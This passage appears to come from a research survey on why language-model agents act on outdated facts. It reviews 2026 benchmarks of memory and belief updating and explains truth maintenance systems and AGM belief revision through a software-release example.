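Agents score lowest when a message is repeated or a subagent fails, where the contracts mostly reward leaving valid work alone. Zeng and colleagues warn against concluding that agents are worst at preserving good work, because the kinds of event use different tasks and a run scores zero if the main agent finishes before the result reaches it. An agent that ignored a repeated message should do reasonably well, so early endings may account for much of the low score of 8.6.

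The researchers also ran the same tasks with batched delivery, in which the main agent received all the results at once, after every subagent had finished. On average, agents completed 29.7% of tasks this way and 26.0% when results arrived one at a time during the work. All nine agents did worse in the second condition, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points. This difference is small next to the 70% of tasks that failed even with batched delivery, so most of the difficulty lies in the tasks themselves or in combining the subagents' work, rather than in the timing. The subagents also ran separately in each condition, so the main agents did not receive identical results.

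Telling the agent to make a new plan does not help much. When three of the agents were instructed to rebuild the remaining plan after every result while keeping finished work, their DRS rose by 2.6 to 3.5 points and they made 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. The researchers do not report whether the agents rebuilt their plans, so the agents may have ignored the instruction or made new plans that were no better. Either way, the instruction does not tell the agent which part of its work the new result affects, which is what it most needs to know.

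How much harm each error does depends on the task. If the release agent misses commit 42, customers may get broken software. If it reruns every test and rewrites the release notes after a spelling correction, it loses an hour or two. The release agent should therefore lean toward redoing work, but an agent that makes payments should be much more reluctant to repeat a step.

### Changes between tasks, and longer tasks

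In several other benchmarks, the environment changes between runs but stays fixed during each one. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) studied servers that give agents tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Across 515 servers, later versions had modified or dropped 54.6% of the original tools. For the test, a language model rewrote the tools of 123 servers over five rounds. On a scale of 1 to 10, GPT-5.4's task score then fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 7.15 to 6.77.

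These drops are weak evidence about outdated beliefs, because the agent starts each task with the current tool descriptions and no memory of the old ones. In one case, the agent made a worse plan by following a new description. The description suggested looking up station codes before searching for train tickets, and the agent then searched between only two stations instead of two whole cities.

*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, March 2026) comes closer, because in some of its tests the agent carries over records from an earlier version of the environment. The study generated 200 versions of an online store. Most models made fewer tool calls with the old records but completed no more of the task, and often less. Without the old records, removing tools lowered GPT-5's success from 0.56 to 0.45 and raised its average number of tool calls from 8.1 to 20.6, as it kept retrying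 tools that no longer worked. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (November 2026) describes a benchmark built around this carry-over problem. The agent works through 16 to 32 tasks in a row, and one to three changes to rules, permissions, resources or tools occur after it has had time to learn how things used to work.

HORIZON, an April 2026 benchmark of long tasks by Wang, Bai and colleagues, found that success dropped sharply on longer tasks, and that the drop came earlier for web tasks than for operating-system and database tasks. Undetected changes were a smaller concern in the analysis than planning and memory, but the study doesn't show how often they caused failures, because its "environment" category also includes pop-up banners and a robot's faulty grip. Missed changes could cause a considerably larger share of failures in a workplace where colleagues keep editing the same files.

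## Why do agents act on an old fact when the new one is available?

An agent can be told about a change and still act on the old fact. Suppose that in the release example, the colleague who adds commit 42 also writes to the agent, "The payment fix is in." To act correctly, the agent must have this message in its context when it decides whether to publish. It must then recognize that the message invalidates an earlier conclusion, although the message mentions neither commit 41 nor the tests, and change its behavior by rerunning the tests. In experiments from 2026, agents often failed to recognize the conflict or change their behavior, even when the new information was in their context.

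### News that doesn't say what it cancels

For *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark implies that an earlier fact is no longer true. In one, a user enjoys cycling to work every day, then months later mentions breaking a leg at basketball but says nothing about cycling. In half of the scenarios, the old and new remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the agent has to work out that a change in one fact affects another, as with the broken leg and cycling. Unrelated conversations surround the two remarks, so the history can reach 150,000 tokens.

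Each scenario comes with three kinds of question:

- **State resolution** asks directly about the old fact, such as whether the user still commutes by bicycle.
- **Premise resistance** takes the old fact for granted, for example by requesting a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
- **Implicit policy adaptation** mentions neither remark. The user might simply ask for a commute plan for the week.

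In the table, the first figure in each pair is for scenarios about a single fact and the second for scenarios about linked facts.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Open request | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% / 69.0% | 30.0% / 14.0% | 71.0% / 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% / 42.0% | 4.0% / 3.5% | 39.0% / 23.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% / 9.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 29.0% / 17.0% | 15.7% |
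| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% / 9.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 11.0% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91.0% / 89.0% | 78.0% / 75.0% | 32.0% / 43.0% | 68.0% |

The models had both remarks in their context, except in the last row, where a memory system called CUPMem supplied the facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the models working without CUPMem. When asked directly, it nearly always recognized that a single fact had changed, but it usually went along with a question that assumed the fact hadn't changed. A direct question prompts the model to compare the old remark with the new one, but in the other two cases it has to make the comparison without being prompted.

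Some expected answers are debatable. One scenario treats a scorpion in the user's boot as a sign that the user has left Portland, but the user could be on a trip. A request that mentions daily cycling could also mean the leg has healed. Experts reviewed every scenario, but the false-premise scores probably still make the models look somewhat worse than they are.

Later scores are higher, but they can't be compared directly with 55.2% because the test setups differ. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) ran all 400 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5 and reports 39.5% with an ordinary memory search and 73.6% after adding a check on each draft answer. Part of the lower score is due to the model not having the new fact, since the search found both the old and the new statement in only 58% of cases. A variant that saw all three questions of a scenario together scored 87.9%,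 but a working agent doesn't see later questions in advance. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only the linked-fact scenarios and presented them as an agent returning to a team after an absence. With Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the simpler methods scored 70.3%, and the paper's own method, which checks each memory against what has changed since, scored 88.8%.

Agents do much better when the update is explicit. A-MEM, a memory system, scored 5.1% on STALE but 88.4% on the explicit updates in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026), where a model with the full history scored 88.8%. The two tests used different answering models, so the questions don't explain the whole gap. But Xiong and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from their method on a test where the replacement facts were explicit, which suggests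 that recognizing an unstated conflict is the harder part. Updating facts that depend on the changed one is harder still. On *MEME*, six memory systems averaged 2.9% on questions that required it.

### State drift

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) define state drift as acting on a stale or incomplete version of the current state even though the relevant fact is in the context. To rule out failed searches, they used a version of the LongMemEval benchmark that puts all the relevant conversations into the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Two judge models from different families both labelled 16 of these failures as drift (44.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 60%). In most of the others, the model either answered when it should have declined or gave its answer in the wrong form.

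Only two of the 16 came from questions about an updated fact, fewer than the name suggests. Ten came from questions that combine several conversations. In one of the ten, a user asks how many fish tanks they have, including the one they set up for a friend's child. The answer is three, but the model says two. It apparently misses the child's one-gallon tank, which the user mentioned once in passing, while the 20-gallon tank has a name and is the subject of a whole conversation. No fact about the tanks had gone out of date, so this is evidence that models overlook facts in their context, and only indirect evidence that they favor old facts over new ones.

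The labels are also uncertain. The DeepSeek judge found 23 cases of drift and GPT-4o found 20, but they agreed on only 16. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.37 between the two judges and 0.67 between two runs of the same judge. The two judges agreed hardly more than chance on why the agent had used the wrong value. Two people labelled 12 deliberately difficult cases from several benchmarks. One found drift in one case and the other in three, while the judge had found it in six.

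Fan and colleagues therefore built StateMemBench (August 2026), in which the cause of each likely error is fixed in advance. Its 234 scenarios use five failure modes. Three of them have a single cause:

| Mode | What happens | Correct answer | Drift answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | A rule sends large bonuses to a retirement account and small ones to checking. A much-discussed bonus of $7,017 is followed by one of $1,517. | Checking | Retirement account |
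| Salience | The model with the best score goes in a paper's main table. A team keeps calling one model its reference, and mentions once that another now scores higher. | The other model | The reference model |
| Sequence | A user orders 10 snack packs a week, so 20 for two weeks, then cuts the weekly order to 7. | 14 | 20 |

Compound scenarios combine several of these causes. The fifth mode, which Fan and colleagues call anti-trap, is a control in which the old answer is still right and an agent fails if it discards that answer. In the release example, a colleague might talk about adding commit 42 but never add it.

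When DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered from the full transcript, its accuracy was 0.149. It was 0.205 with the best existing method, a similarity search, and 0.363 with Fan and colleagues' system, StateMem. StateMem turns each message into short statements, marks those that later ones replace, and flags values calculated from something that has changed. Most of the gain came from marking replaced statements, which raised accuracy from 0.174 to 0.298. Flagging calculated values didn't help overall (accuracy was 0.373 without it), partly because in the longer anti-trap scenarios it led the system to abandon answers that were still right.

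The low scores are partly by design, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which a weaker model usually made the intended error. They also designed StateMem around the kinds of error the test covers, and they treat its gain as an upper bound. On the full LongMemEval, StateMem scored 0.656 and the plain transcript scored 0.666.

More reasoning didn't fix the problem in a small test. On 50 LongMemEval questions, turning on DeepSeek's reasoning trace (the working it writes before answering) lowered accuracy from 84% to 76%. It corrected three wrong answers but made seven right ones wrong, including the one about the fish tanks. The drop could easily be chance (p = 0.34), and the test doesn't rule out a modest benefit. More specific instructions did help. Fan and colleagues asked the small model Qwen3.5-9B to write out the history of each relevant value, with turn numbers, before answering.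 On 60 StateMemBench scenarios, it then scored at least 0.567 with every memory system they tried, while StateMem scored 0.283. This method works only if the transcript fits in the model's context.

### How an old value wins

The best-studied explanation is interference, in which earlier values of a fact make it harder to recall the latest one. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested 39 models on lists that repeatedly assigned new values to 46 categories, such as "impressionism" and later "baroque" for visual art. The models named the latest value 94% of the time when each category had three values, but only 3% when each had 300. From the same long lists, they recalled the first value 25% of the time. Their wrong answers were mostly earlier values from the right category and almost never invented ones. Larger models were not reliably better, but Claude Opus 4.5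 recalled the latest values nearly as well as the first.

A list with 300 values in each of 46 categories has 13,800 entries, so length could explain part of the decline. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by holding length constant. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect on long prompts that gave only one value for the fact. When the prompt also contained old values, it made 333 errors, and 331 of them were old values of the right fact. Stronger models have largely overcome this simple version of the problem. With 256 old values in the prompt, GPT-4o gave an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, but GPT-5 answered all 36 correctly.

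Studies differ on which outdated values models tend to use. Chattaraj and Raj found that models favored the earliest values, while Guo and colleagues found that they favored the most recent ones. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models at first mistakenly gave values from shortly before the latest one, then gave older values as updates accumulated. *Learning to Forget* (2026) reports that telling the model to ignore earlier values helped only slightly in that experiment.

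Guo and colleagues also looked inside the smaller models. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, a simple classifier that read its internal activations still gave the current value a probability of 84.8% on average. With shuffled labels the figure was at most 6.4%. The model had therefore kept the current value but not used it. The researchers trace this to attention, the mechanism that weighs each earlier piece of text when a model produces the next word. In a simplified model with one layer:

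> P(current) / P(any old value) = e^(s_c/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

Here s_c is the attention score of the current value, sⱼ is the score of the j-th old value, and T sets how strongly the model favors high scores. If the current value gets three times the weight of each old one, the model picks it 75% of the time when there is one old value, but only 43% of the time when there are four.

Experiments that alter the models show that attention to old values causes some of these errors in small open models. Shifting attention from old values to the current one corrected 395 of 467 old-value errors in Llama-3.1-8B, though this isn't a practical fix because the researchers had to identify the current value first. Chao and colleagues found that correct answers on STALE go with more attention to the new remark, but this is only a correlation. It is conjecture that attention also explains the mistakes of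 the largest agents.

Those agents still fail on harder histories. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between warehouse slots, and asked what a slot now held. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although both got all 40 right when given the final state directly. The models had to work out the current fact by replaying the log, so they failed to derive the new fact rather than preferring the old one. A working agent may be able to avoid this failure simply by checking what is in the slot.

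**Repeated or prominent mentions** of an old value can also lead an agent to use it. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, a message described a preference as a past choice that no longer applied. Moving this message closer to the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's old-value errors from 14.8% to 36.7%, though GPT-4o made none in either position. Surrounding text also affects accuracy. Murshed compared two memory methods that put the same statement first for all 468 questions. When the model didn't see dates, its accuracy with the two methods differed by 65.6 percentage points because the rest of the context was different.

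Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, tested whether repeating an outdated conclusion misleads a subagent that inherits notes from a main agent. The subagent received the raw data needed to work out the answer, one correct note and up to 32 copies of the outdated conclusion. With 32 copies, Qwen3-1.7B scored 19 points lower than with the raw data alone, while neutral text of the same length did not lower its score. The versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters resisted the copies. But when the researchers removed the correct note, all four models followed the outdated conclusion in 69% to 97% of cases, even though they could have worked out the right answer from the data. The larger models had evidently been comparing the notes with each other, not with the data. A summary containing the words "tests pass, ready to publish" could mislead a release agent in the same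 way if no other note contradicts it. The models tested were small, and a stronger one might work out the answer from the data.

The same habit could explain why agents **don't recompute derived values**, like the 20 snack packs. StateMemBench shows that models repeat the old total, but it doesn't show why. Copying a number already in the text may be easier than calculating a new one.

**Questions that presuppose the old fact** clearly mislead models. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system running on GPT-4o-mini. Its search ranked the old evidence first about as often for these false-premise questions (84.5%) as for direct questions (88.2%). Yet when the search also found the new evidence, LightMem failed on 99.0% of the false-premise questions and 56.1% of the direct ones. The difference must therefore arise mostly when the model writes its answer, not when it searches memory.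 Training that rewards models for going along with users is a plausible cause, but Chao and colleagues didn't test it.

### Marking old facts, and acting on the marks

Deleting old facts would stop agents from acting on them, but agents sometimes need them. An agent asked where someone used to live needs the former address, even though it would be wrong to send a delivery there. *A-TMA* (Shi, Tang and Tung, 2026) describes an addition to existing memory systems that keeps both old and new facts and labels each record as current, historical or part of a transition. The paper measures storage, search and answering separately, since any of the three can go wrong. In one user profile, the memory system Zep found the needed evidence for 81.2% of questions but answered only 42.5% correctly. With the labels, it answered 72.5% correctly. Across all ten profiles, accuracy on questions with conflicting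 facts rose from 0.480 to 0.720.

Labels help only if the system notices that a fact has changed. When new evidence arrived, LightMem retrieved the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases but flagged only 3.3% of these entries as needing an update. Chao and colleagues designed CUPMem in response. For each old entry that the new evidence might affect, including entries about related matters, a model must keep it, replace it, mark it stale or mark it unresolved. The answering model then treats only the active entries as current.

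CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%, but it answered about 90% of direct questions correctly and only 32% to 43% of open requests. So its memory usually held the right verdict, but its answers to open requests often didn't reflect it.

Sun and He attribute part of this gap to answers that depend on an old fact without stating it. A weekend plan full of Seattle parks doesn't contain the sentence "the user lives in Seattle", so a checker that goes through the plan's claims finds nothing to correct. When GPT-5.5 checked answers this way, it caught the outdated premise in 88% of answers to direct questions but only 38% of answers to open requests. Their system, StateAuditor, instead lists what has changed about the user and checks whether the draft fits each change.

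The version of the check that scored 73.6% also needlessly rewrote 80% of the answers that had no conflict in them, mostly to ask the user to confirm something. A version that only made repairs rewrote 3% of these answers and scored 72.3%.

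## How did truth maintenance systems withdraw conclusions whose reasons had failed?

In the release example, commit 42 undermines some of the agent's conclusions but not others. An agent that can't tell which are affected has to start again or carry on with beliefs that have lost their support. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers worked on this problem for programs that reason from assumptions. For example, a program that looks for the fault in an electronic circuit assumes that every component works and predicts the voltages. When a measurement doesn't match a prediction, the program has to give up at least one assumption.

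The simplest method is to undo the most recent assumption and try again, but this wastes work. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) gives a puzzle with three unknowns, x, y and z, each either 0 or 1. A slow calculation turns each unknown into a number. The numbers for x and y must differ, and so must those for y and z. Checking all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 calculations. Undoing the latest choice first takes 14, because the program changes z even when the conflict is between x and y, and it repeats calculations whose results it has thrown away. A program that records what each result depends on does six.

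A truth maintenance system (TMS) records conclusions and the reasons for them. A separate problem solver draws the conclusions and passes each one to the TMS with its reasons. The TMS then determines which conclusions still have support. In an AI agent, the language model would be the problem solver.

### Doyle's IN and OUT

Jon Doyle described an influential early TMS in 1979. It stores each statement as a node, labeled IN if the program currently believes the statement and OUT if it does not. A statement labeled OUT is not necessarily false, since the program may simply have no reason to believe it.

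Each reason, called a justification, has two lists. The inlist contains the nodes that must be IN, and the outlist contains the nodes that must be OUT. A justification is valid when both conditions hold, and a node is IN if it has at least one valid justification. If both lists are empty, the justification is always valid and the node is a premise. The outlist lets a program assume something until it has evidence to the contrary.

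The release example needs eight nodes. Nodes 3 and 7 start with no justification, and the agent makes each a premise when it gets the corresponding news.

| Node | Must be IN | Must be OUT | Before commit 42 | Agent records commit 42 | Tests pass on 42 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. In hour 1, the agent read main as commit 41 | – | – | IN | IN | IN |
| 2. The tests passed on commit 41 | – | – | IN | IN | IN |
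| 3. Main is at commit 42 | – | – | OUT | IN | IN |
| 4. Main is at commit 41 | 1 | 3 | IN | OUT | OUT |
| 5. The team would ship commit 41 | 4 | – | IN | OUT | OUT |
| 6. The release may be published | 2 and 5, or 3 and 7 | – | IN | OUT | IN |
| 7. The tests passed on commit 42 | – | – | OUT | OUT | IN |
| 8. The tests need to run again | 3 | 7 | OUT | IN | OUT |

When the agent records commit 42, node 3 goes IN, and the system follows the links from node 3 to the nodes whose justifications mention it. Node 4 requires node 3 to be OUT, so it loses its only valid justification and goes OUT. Nodes 5 and 6 then lose their support and go OUT too. Node 8 goes IN, because main has moved and nobody has tested the new commit. The system doesn't change nodes 1 and 2, since neither depends on node 3. Once the tests pass on commit 42, node 6 goes IN again for a different reason.

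The system keeps nodes that go OUT, along with their justifications. Suppose a colleague removes commit 42 before anyone has tested it, and node 3's justification lists this possibility as an exception. Node 3 then goes OUT, and nodes 4, 5 and 6 return to IN without another test run.

A conclusion's support must also not depend on the conclusion itself. Suppose an agent notes that the release is ready because the tests passed, and also notes that the tests must have passed because the release is ready. The two notes justify each other, so Doyle's system leaves both OUT unless one has independent support.

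**Backtracking** deals with a conflict whose cause the program doesn't yet know. Suppose nobody reports commit 42, but in hour 7 the agent sees a build log that shows main at commit 42. The agent assumes the log is right unless it turns out to be faulty, and marks this assumption and node 4 as contradictory. The system then traces the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it, which here are node 4 and the node for the log. An assumption is a node whose current justification needs some other node to be OUT.

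The system then picks one of them as the culprit and adds a justification that brings one of the culprit's exceptions IN. If it picks node 4, the new justification gives the hour-1 reading and the correctness of the log as reasons to believe that main is at commit 42. Nodes 4, 5 and 6 go OUT, as before. If it picks the log, "the log is faulty" goes IN, and the agent still believes that it may publish commit 41. The recorded reasons narrow the choice to two candidates but don't show which one is wrong.

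### De Kleer's sets of assumptions

Doyle's system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer found this frustrating in his work on circuits, where he wanted to compare several possible explanations of the same behavior. Switching between sets was awkward, and a node could flip between IN and OUT many times while the system resolved a series of contradictions.

De Kleer's assumption-based TMS (ATMS) replaces IN and OUT with a label that lists sets of assumptions from which a statement follows. The label leaves out any set that contains another listed set, since the smaller one is enough. It also leaves out any set that includes a "nogood", a combination of assumptions the system has found to be contradictory. Any other set without a nogood that supports the statement must contain one of the listed sets.

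For the release, take four assumptions. M41 is "main is at commit 41", M42 is "main is at commit 42", D is "commit 42 changes only the documentation", and T is "the test machine gives correct results". The set {M41, M42} is a nogood. To find the label of a conclusion, the ATMS takes one set from the label of each premise, merges them in every possible way, and removes the contradictory and redundant results:

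> "The code to be shipped behaves like commit 41": {{M41}, {M42, D}}
>
> "Commit 41 works": {{T}}
>
> "The release may be published": {{M41, T}, {M42, D, T}}

In hour 1 the agent's assumptions are M41 and T. The label of the last statement includes {M41, T}, so the agent may publish. When commit 42 arrives, the agent's assumptions become M42 and T. Neither set in the label is a subset of {M42, T}, so the conclusion no longer holds. The agent can see from the second set that adding D would be enough to restore it. It could therefore read the new commit before spending an hour on tests, and if it finds only a spelling correction in the documentation, it can publish.

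If the tests run anyway and pass on commit 42, the label gains the set {M42, T}. The ATMS then drops {M42, D, T}, because the conclusion no longer depends on D.

When commit 42 arrived, the agent changed which assumptions it uses, but no label changed. If the colleague removes the commit, the agent can switch back to {M41, T}. The agent could instead have declared M41 itself a nogood. De Kleer similarly recommends withdrawing a justification by attaching an extra assumption to it and later contradicting that assumption. But reversing a nogood takes a lot of computation, since the system may have to restore other nogoods and revise the label of every node. Permanent nogoods suit circuit diagnosis, where a broken component stays broken, better than they suit a branch that can return to an earlier commit.

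The main difficulty is the number of possible sets. With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ sets, so the release, with four assumptions, has 16, and the nogood rules out four of them. With 1,000 assumptions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰. De Kleer reports that the method can still be practical at that size, because the system stores only the smallest supporting sets and a small nogood rules out every larger set that contains it. But labels tend to grow very quickly on complex problems. The ATMS is also built to find all solutions, and controlling it to find just one takes extra work. A working agent usually needs only one current set of beliefs, so Doyle's design seems the better fit for most of them. De Kleer's labels are more useful for the few conclusions on which an irreversible action depends.

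### How much to give up

Neither the circuit puzzle nor the build log shows how a program should choose between assumptions when any of them could be wrong. Philosophers and logicians worked on this question too, and the leading answer is the AGM theory, which takes its name from a 1985 paper by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set K that includes everything that follows logically from them. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes a belief p. Expansion, K + p, adds p and its consequences. To revise K by a new belief p, the agent first removes the opposite of p (written ¬p) and then adds p:

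> K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Contraction should remove no more than it has to. The agent looks at the largest subsets of K that don't imply p and keeps only the beliefs shared by the best of them. To choose the best, it can rank its beliefs by "entrenchment", or how much it would lose by giving each one up. A law of nature normally ranks above a single observation. In the build-log case, the agent can't keep both "main is at commit 41" and "the log is right". If a log from a minute ago ranks above a reading from six hours ago, the agent drops the reading. The theory uses the kind of ranking that Doyle's backtracking needs, but somebody still has to supply it.

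The rules also protect unrelated beliefs less than "minimal change" suggests. They allow an agent to discard everything except the new belief and its consequences whenever that belief contradicts an old one. A release agent that learned of commit 42 could follow the rules and still forget both its checklist and the instruction to ask before publishing. Later researchers added conditions to rule this out. Doyle's system avoids the problem because it relabels only nodes that depend on the change. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues' test of agents that receive late results scores how well an agent preserves valid work.

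Under another AGM rule, called Recovery, an agent that removes a belief and then adds it back should regain everything it believed before. Suppose someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later they learn from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery would restore their beliefs in both the son and the daughter, although the novel is still no evidence for either. A TMS that recorded the book as the reason for both beliefs would leave them OUT.

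Two agents can also hold the same beliefs for different reasons. In another example from the encyclopedia, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these beliefs independently, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party opposes it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to. No one could have predicted this difference from a list of their original beliefs. One variant of the theory therefore stores only a belief base, the set of beliefs that an agent holds independently, and automatically drops conclusions that the base no longer supports.

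### A wrong belief or a changed world

The AGM rules describe revision. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that the rules need drastic changes to describe an update, in which the world has changed. The following example, also from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how revision and update can give different answers.

An agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells it that there is a book, it should conclude that there is no magazine. If someone instead tells it that a person has since put a book on the table, it should not conclude this, because the magazine may have been there all along. The new belief in both cases is "there is a book on the table".

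Write [K] for the situations that the agent considers possible and [p] for those in which p is true. When the two overlap, revision keeps only the overlap, whereas update moves each possible situation separately:

> Revision: [K ∗ p] = [K] ∩ [p]
>
> Update: [K ⋄ p] = the union, over every w in [K], of the situations in [p] closest to w

The agent starts with two possibilities, "book only" and "magazine only". Revision eliminates "magazine only", while update turns it into "book and magazine", because adding a book doesn't remove a magazine.

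A new observation doesn't always reveal which kind of change is needed. If the release agent reads that main is at commit 42 in hour 8, main may have moved, or the agent may have read the wrong branch in hour 1. The date of commit 42 could settle this, because if the commit was already on main yesterday, the first reading was wrong. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, point out that Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of update always explains an observation by a recent change, so an agent that followed it would never consider that it had read the wrong branch.

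Identifying the cause of a change also helps, because the same cause may have affected other things. Boutilier (1994), in *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update*, describes a warehouse program waiting for several trucks. Truck A is late, and the most plausible explanation is snow on Route 1, so the program expects trucks B and D, which use the same road, to be late too. If B arrives on time, snow becomes an unlikely explanation, and the program no longer has a reason to expect D to be late. Boutilier argues that people can rank the likelihood of events like snow and breakdowns more easily than they can say which possible situations are "closest", as Katsuno and Mendelzon's definition requires.

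An agent that acts and then looks at the result needs to predict a change and also rule out possibilities. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, write this as follows, where b is the set of states the agent considers possible, α is its action and o is what it then observes:

> b′ = prog(b, α) ∩ S(o)

The first part, prog(b, α), contains every state the action could lead to. S(o) contains the states that fit the observation. In their example, the command to shut down a running computer may leave it on or off, and looking at the computer rules out one of these states. The Gemini CLI agent didn't check the result of its command to create a folder, so it never ruled out that the command had failed.

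Much of the difference between revision and update disappears if every statement includes a time. Friedman and Halpern point out that revision allows the world to change, as long as the truth of the statements describing it doesn't. "Main was at commit 41 at 9:00" stays true even after main moves to another commit. They show that if each statement p is replaced by a series of statements of the form "p is true at time m", Katsuno and Mendelzon's update meets every requirement of AGM revision except a complete ranking of the possibilities by plausibility. A release agent that recorded its reading with a time could therefore keep that record when commit 42 arrived, and withdraw only the conclusion that main was still at commit 41.

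### What a record of reasons can't do

A TMS does not interpret the statements it stores. De Kleer's system treats each one as a symbol, so it can't detect that "main is at commit 41" conflicts with "main is at commit 42" unless the problem solver reports the conflict. The problem solver also has to recognize when two differently worded statements mean the same thing and attach them to the same node. If a colleague writes "The payment fix is in" and the agent stores this as a new, unconnected node, node 3 stays OUT and the release still appears safe to publish.

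The problem solver must also supply the justifications, which is the hard part for recent language-model agents that borrow these ideas. If the agent leaves node 5 out of the reasons for node 6, commit 42 has no effect on the decision to publish. If it lists too many reasons, harmless changes make it withdraw good conclusions. Even a careful list can miss an exception. The reasons for node 5 leave out the assumption that the team ships whatever is on main, so node 5 stays IN if the team decides to ship from another branch.

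The system also doesn't check for changes in the world. In the original release example, nobody tells the agent about commit 42, so node 3 stays OUT from hour 5 to hour 8. Every label is correct given the recorded justifications, but the agent publishes untested code. Node 3 has the same label whether the agent checked main a minute ago and found nothing new or hasn't checked since hour 1. The outlist lets the agent keep an assumption as long as no contrary news has been recorded, which is reasonable for a fact that rarely changes but risky for a branch that colleagues edit all day.

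The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that belief revision theory is concerned with consistency more than truth. If the Gemini CLI agent had used a TMS and recorded "I ran the command" as its reason to believe that the folder existed, the TMS would have kept that belief IN while the files disappeared.

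## Can language-model agents track what their conclusions depend on?

A truth maintenance system can withdraw a conclusion only if it has a record of the reasons for it. In 2026 several research teams built memory systems in which a language model extracts these reasons from conversations and tool results. When the reasons are stated next to the conclusions they support, a good model records almost all of them, and agents rarely act on a conclusion whose reasons no longer hold. The model misses many more reasons when they appear elsewhere, and agents then make more unsafe decisions.

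### Why news of a failure misses the conclusion

Wang and colleagues describe a simulated assistant that published a library after someone had revoked the key behind it. They trace the mistake to timing. The assistant could see the reasons when it verified the library, because the user had just pasted them. It could no longer see them when the news about the key arrived, and neither that news nor the later request to publish included the connection between the key and the library.

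A memory system normally shows the model only a small part of what it stores. In these tests, each search returned a window of about ten records. Wang and colleagues argue that, because of this limit, no model, however capable, can always tell a stale verdict from a sound one. Suppose two stores are identical except that one also records the key's failure, and a search for the library returns the same records from both, including "the library passed verification" but nothing about the key. The model receives identical text in both cases, so it makes the same decision, or chooses with the same probabilities. But publishing is unsafe if the key has failed, and holding the library back is a needless delay if it hasn't. The model can avoid this problem by verifying the library again, but the memory was supposed to make that unnecessary. Otherwise, something outside the window has to change the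 text the model receives.

The argument is sound, but it covers only windows that contain nothing about the failed premise. In the experiments, the agent often published failing objects even when the window did contain a record about that premise. When it relied on an outdated verdict without checking it, the agent published 645 of 657 failing objects if the window held no such record and 199 of 318 if it held one. Even when the models that wrote and read the memory could see the whole store, the agent published 25% of the objects whose premises had failed. All of these roles used GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off, so a model that reasons first might connect more of these chains, though it would have had nothing to connect in the 657 cases without a record.

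### How Tether works

Their system, Tether, stores dependencies while they are in view and uses them later:

1. After each session, a language model reads the transcript and about ten related records, and stores the new facts as single sentences.
2. With each verification result, the model also lists the exact versions of the objects on which that result depends. It may record a pass only if the verification tool returned one.
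3. When a request arrives, an ordinary program follows these links through the entire store and looks for failed premises.
4. If the program finds one, the agent sees the dependent verdict as "unknown" instead of "passed", and normally checks again.

The links follow a simple rule. Let own(v) be true if version v has no fault of its own, and let u₁ to uₙ be the versions on which v directly depends:

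> pass(v) = own(v) ∧ pass(u₁) ∧ … ∧ pass(uₙ)

The program also treats a premise as doubtful if the store mentions a newer version of the same object, which is cautious because the older version may still be fine. The program does not change the stored verdicts, so a verdict counts as passing again once all its premises do, much as a node in Doyle's system can return to IN. A variant that overwrote the stored verdicts raised unsafe publication from 0.3% to 2.0%, apparently because the model, when writing later records, then read values that no session had stated.

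Wang and colleagues tested Tether on FALLOUT, a program that generates long histories of interdependent objects, such as keys, libraries and services. The main test has 60 simulated worlds and requires decisions on 2,903 objects. A language model that isn't given the hypothesis writes the user's messages. News of a failure arrives at least five sessions after the conclusions it undermines. An agent without memory goes through each history once, so every memory system starts from the same conversations.

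The table covers objects that had no fault of their own but depended, directly or indirectly, on something that had failed. The number of checks is an average over all objects.

| Memory | Share of these objects published | Checks per object |
| --- | --- | --- |
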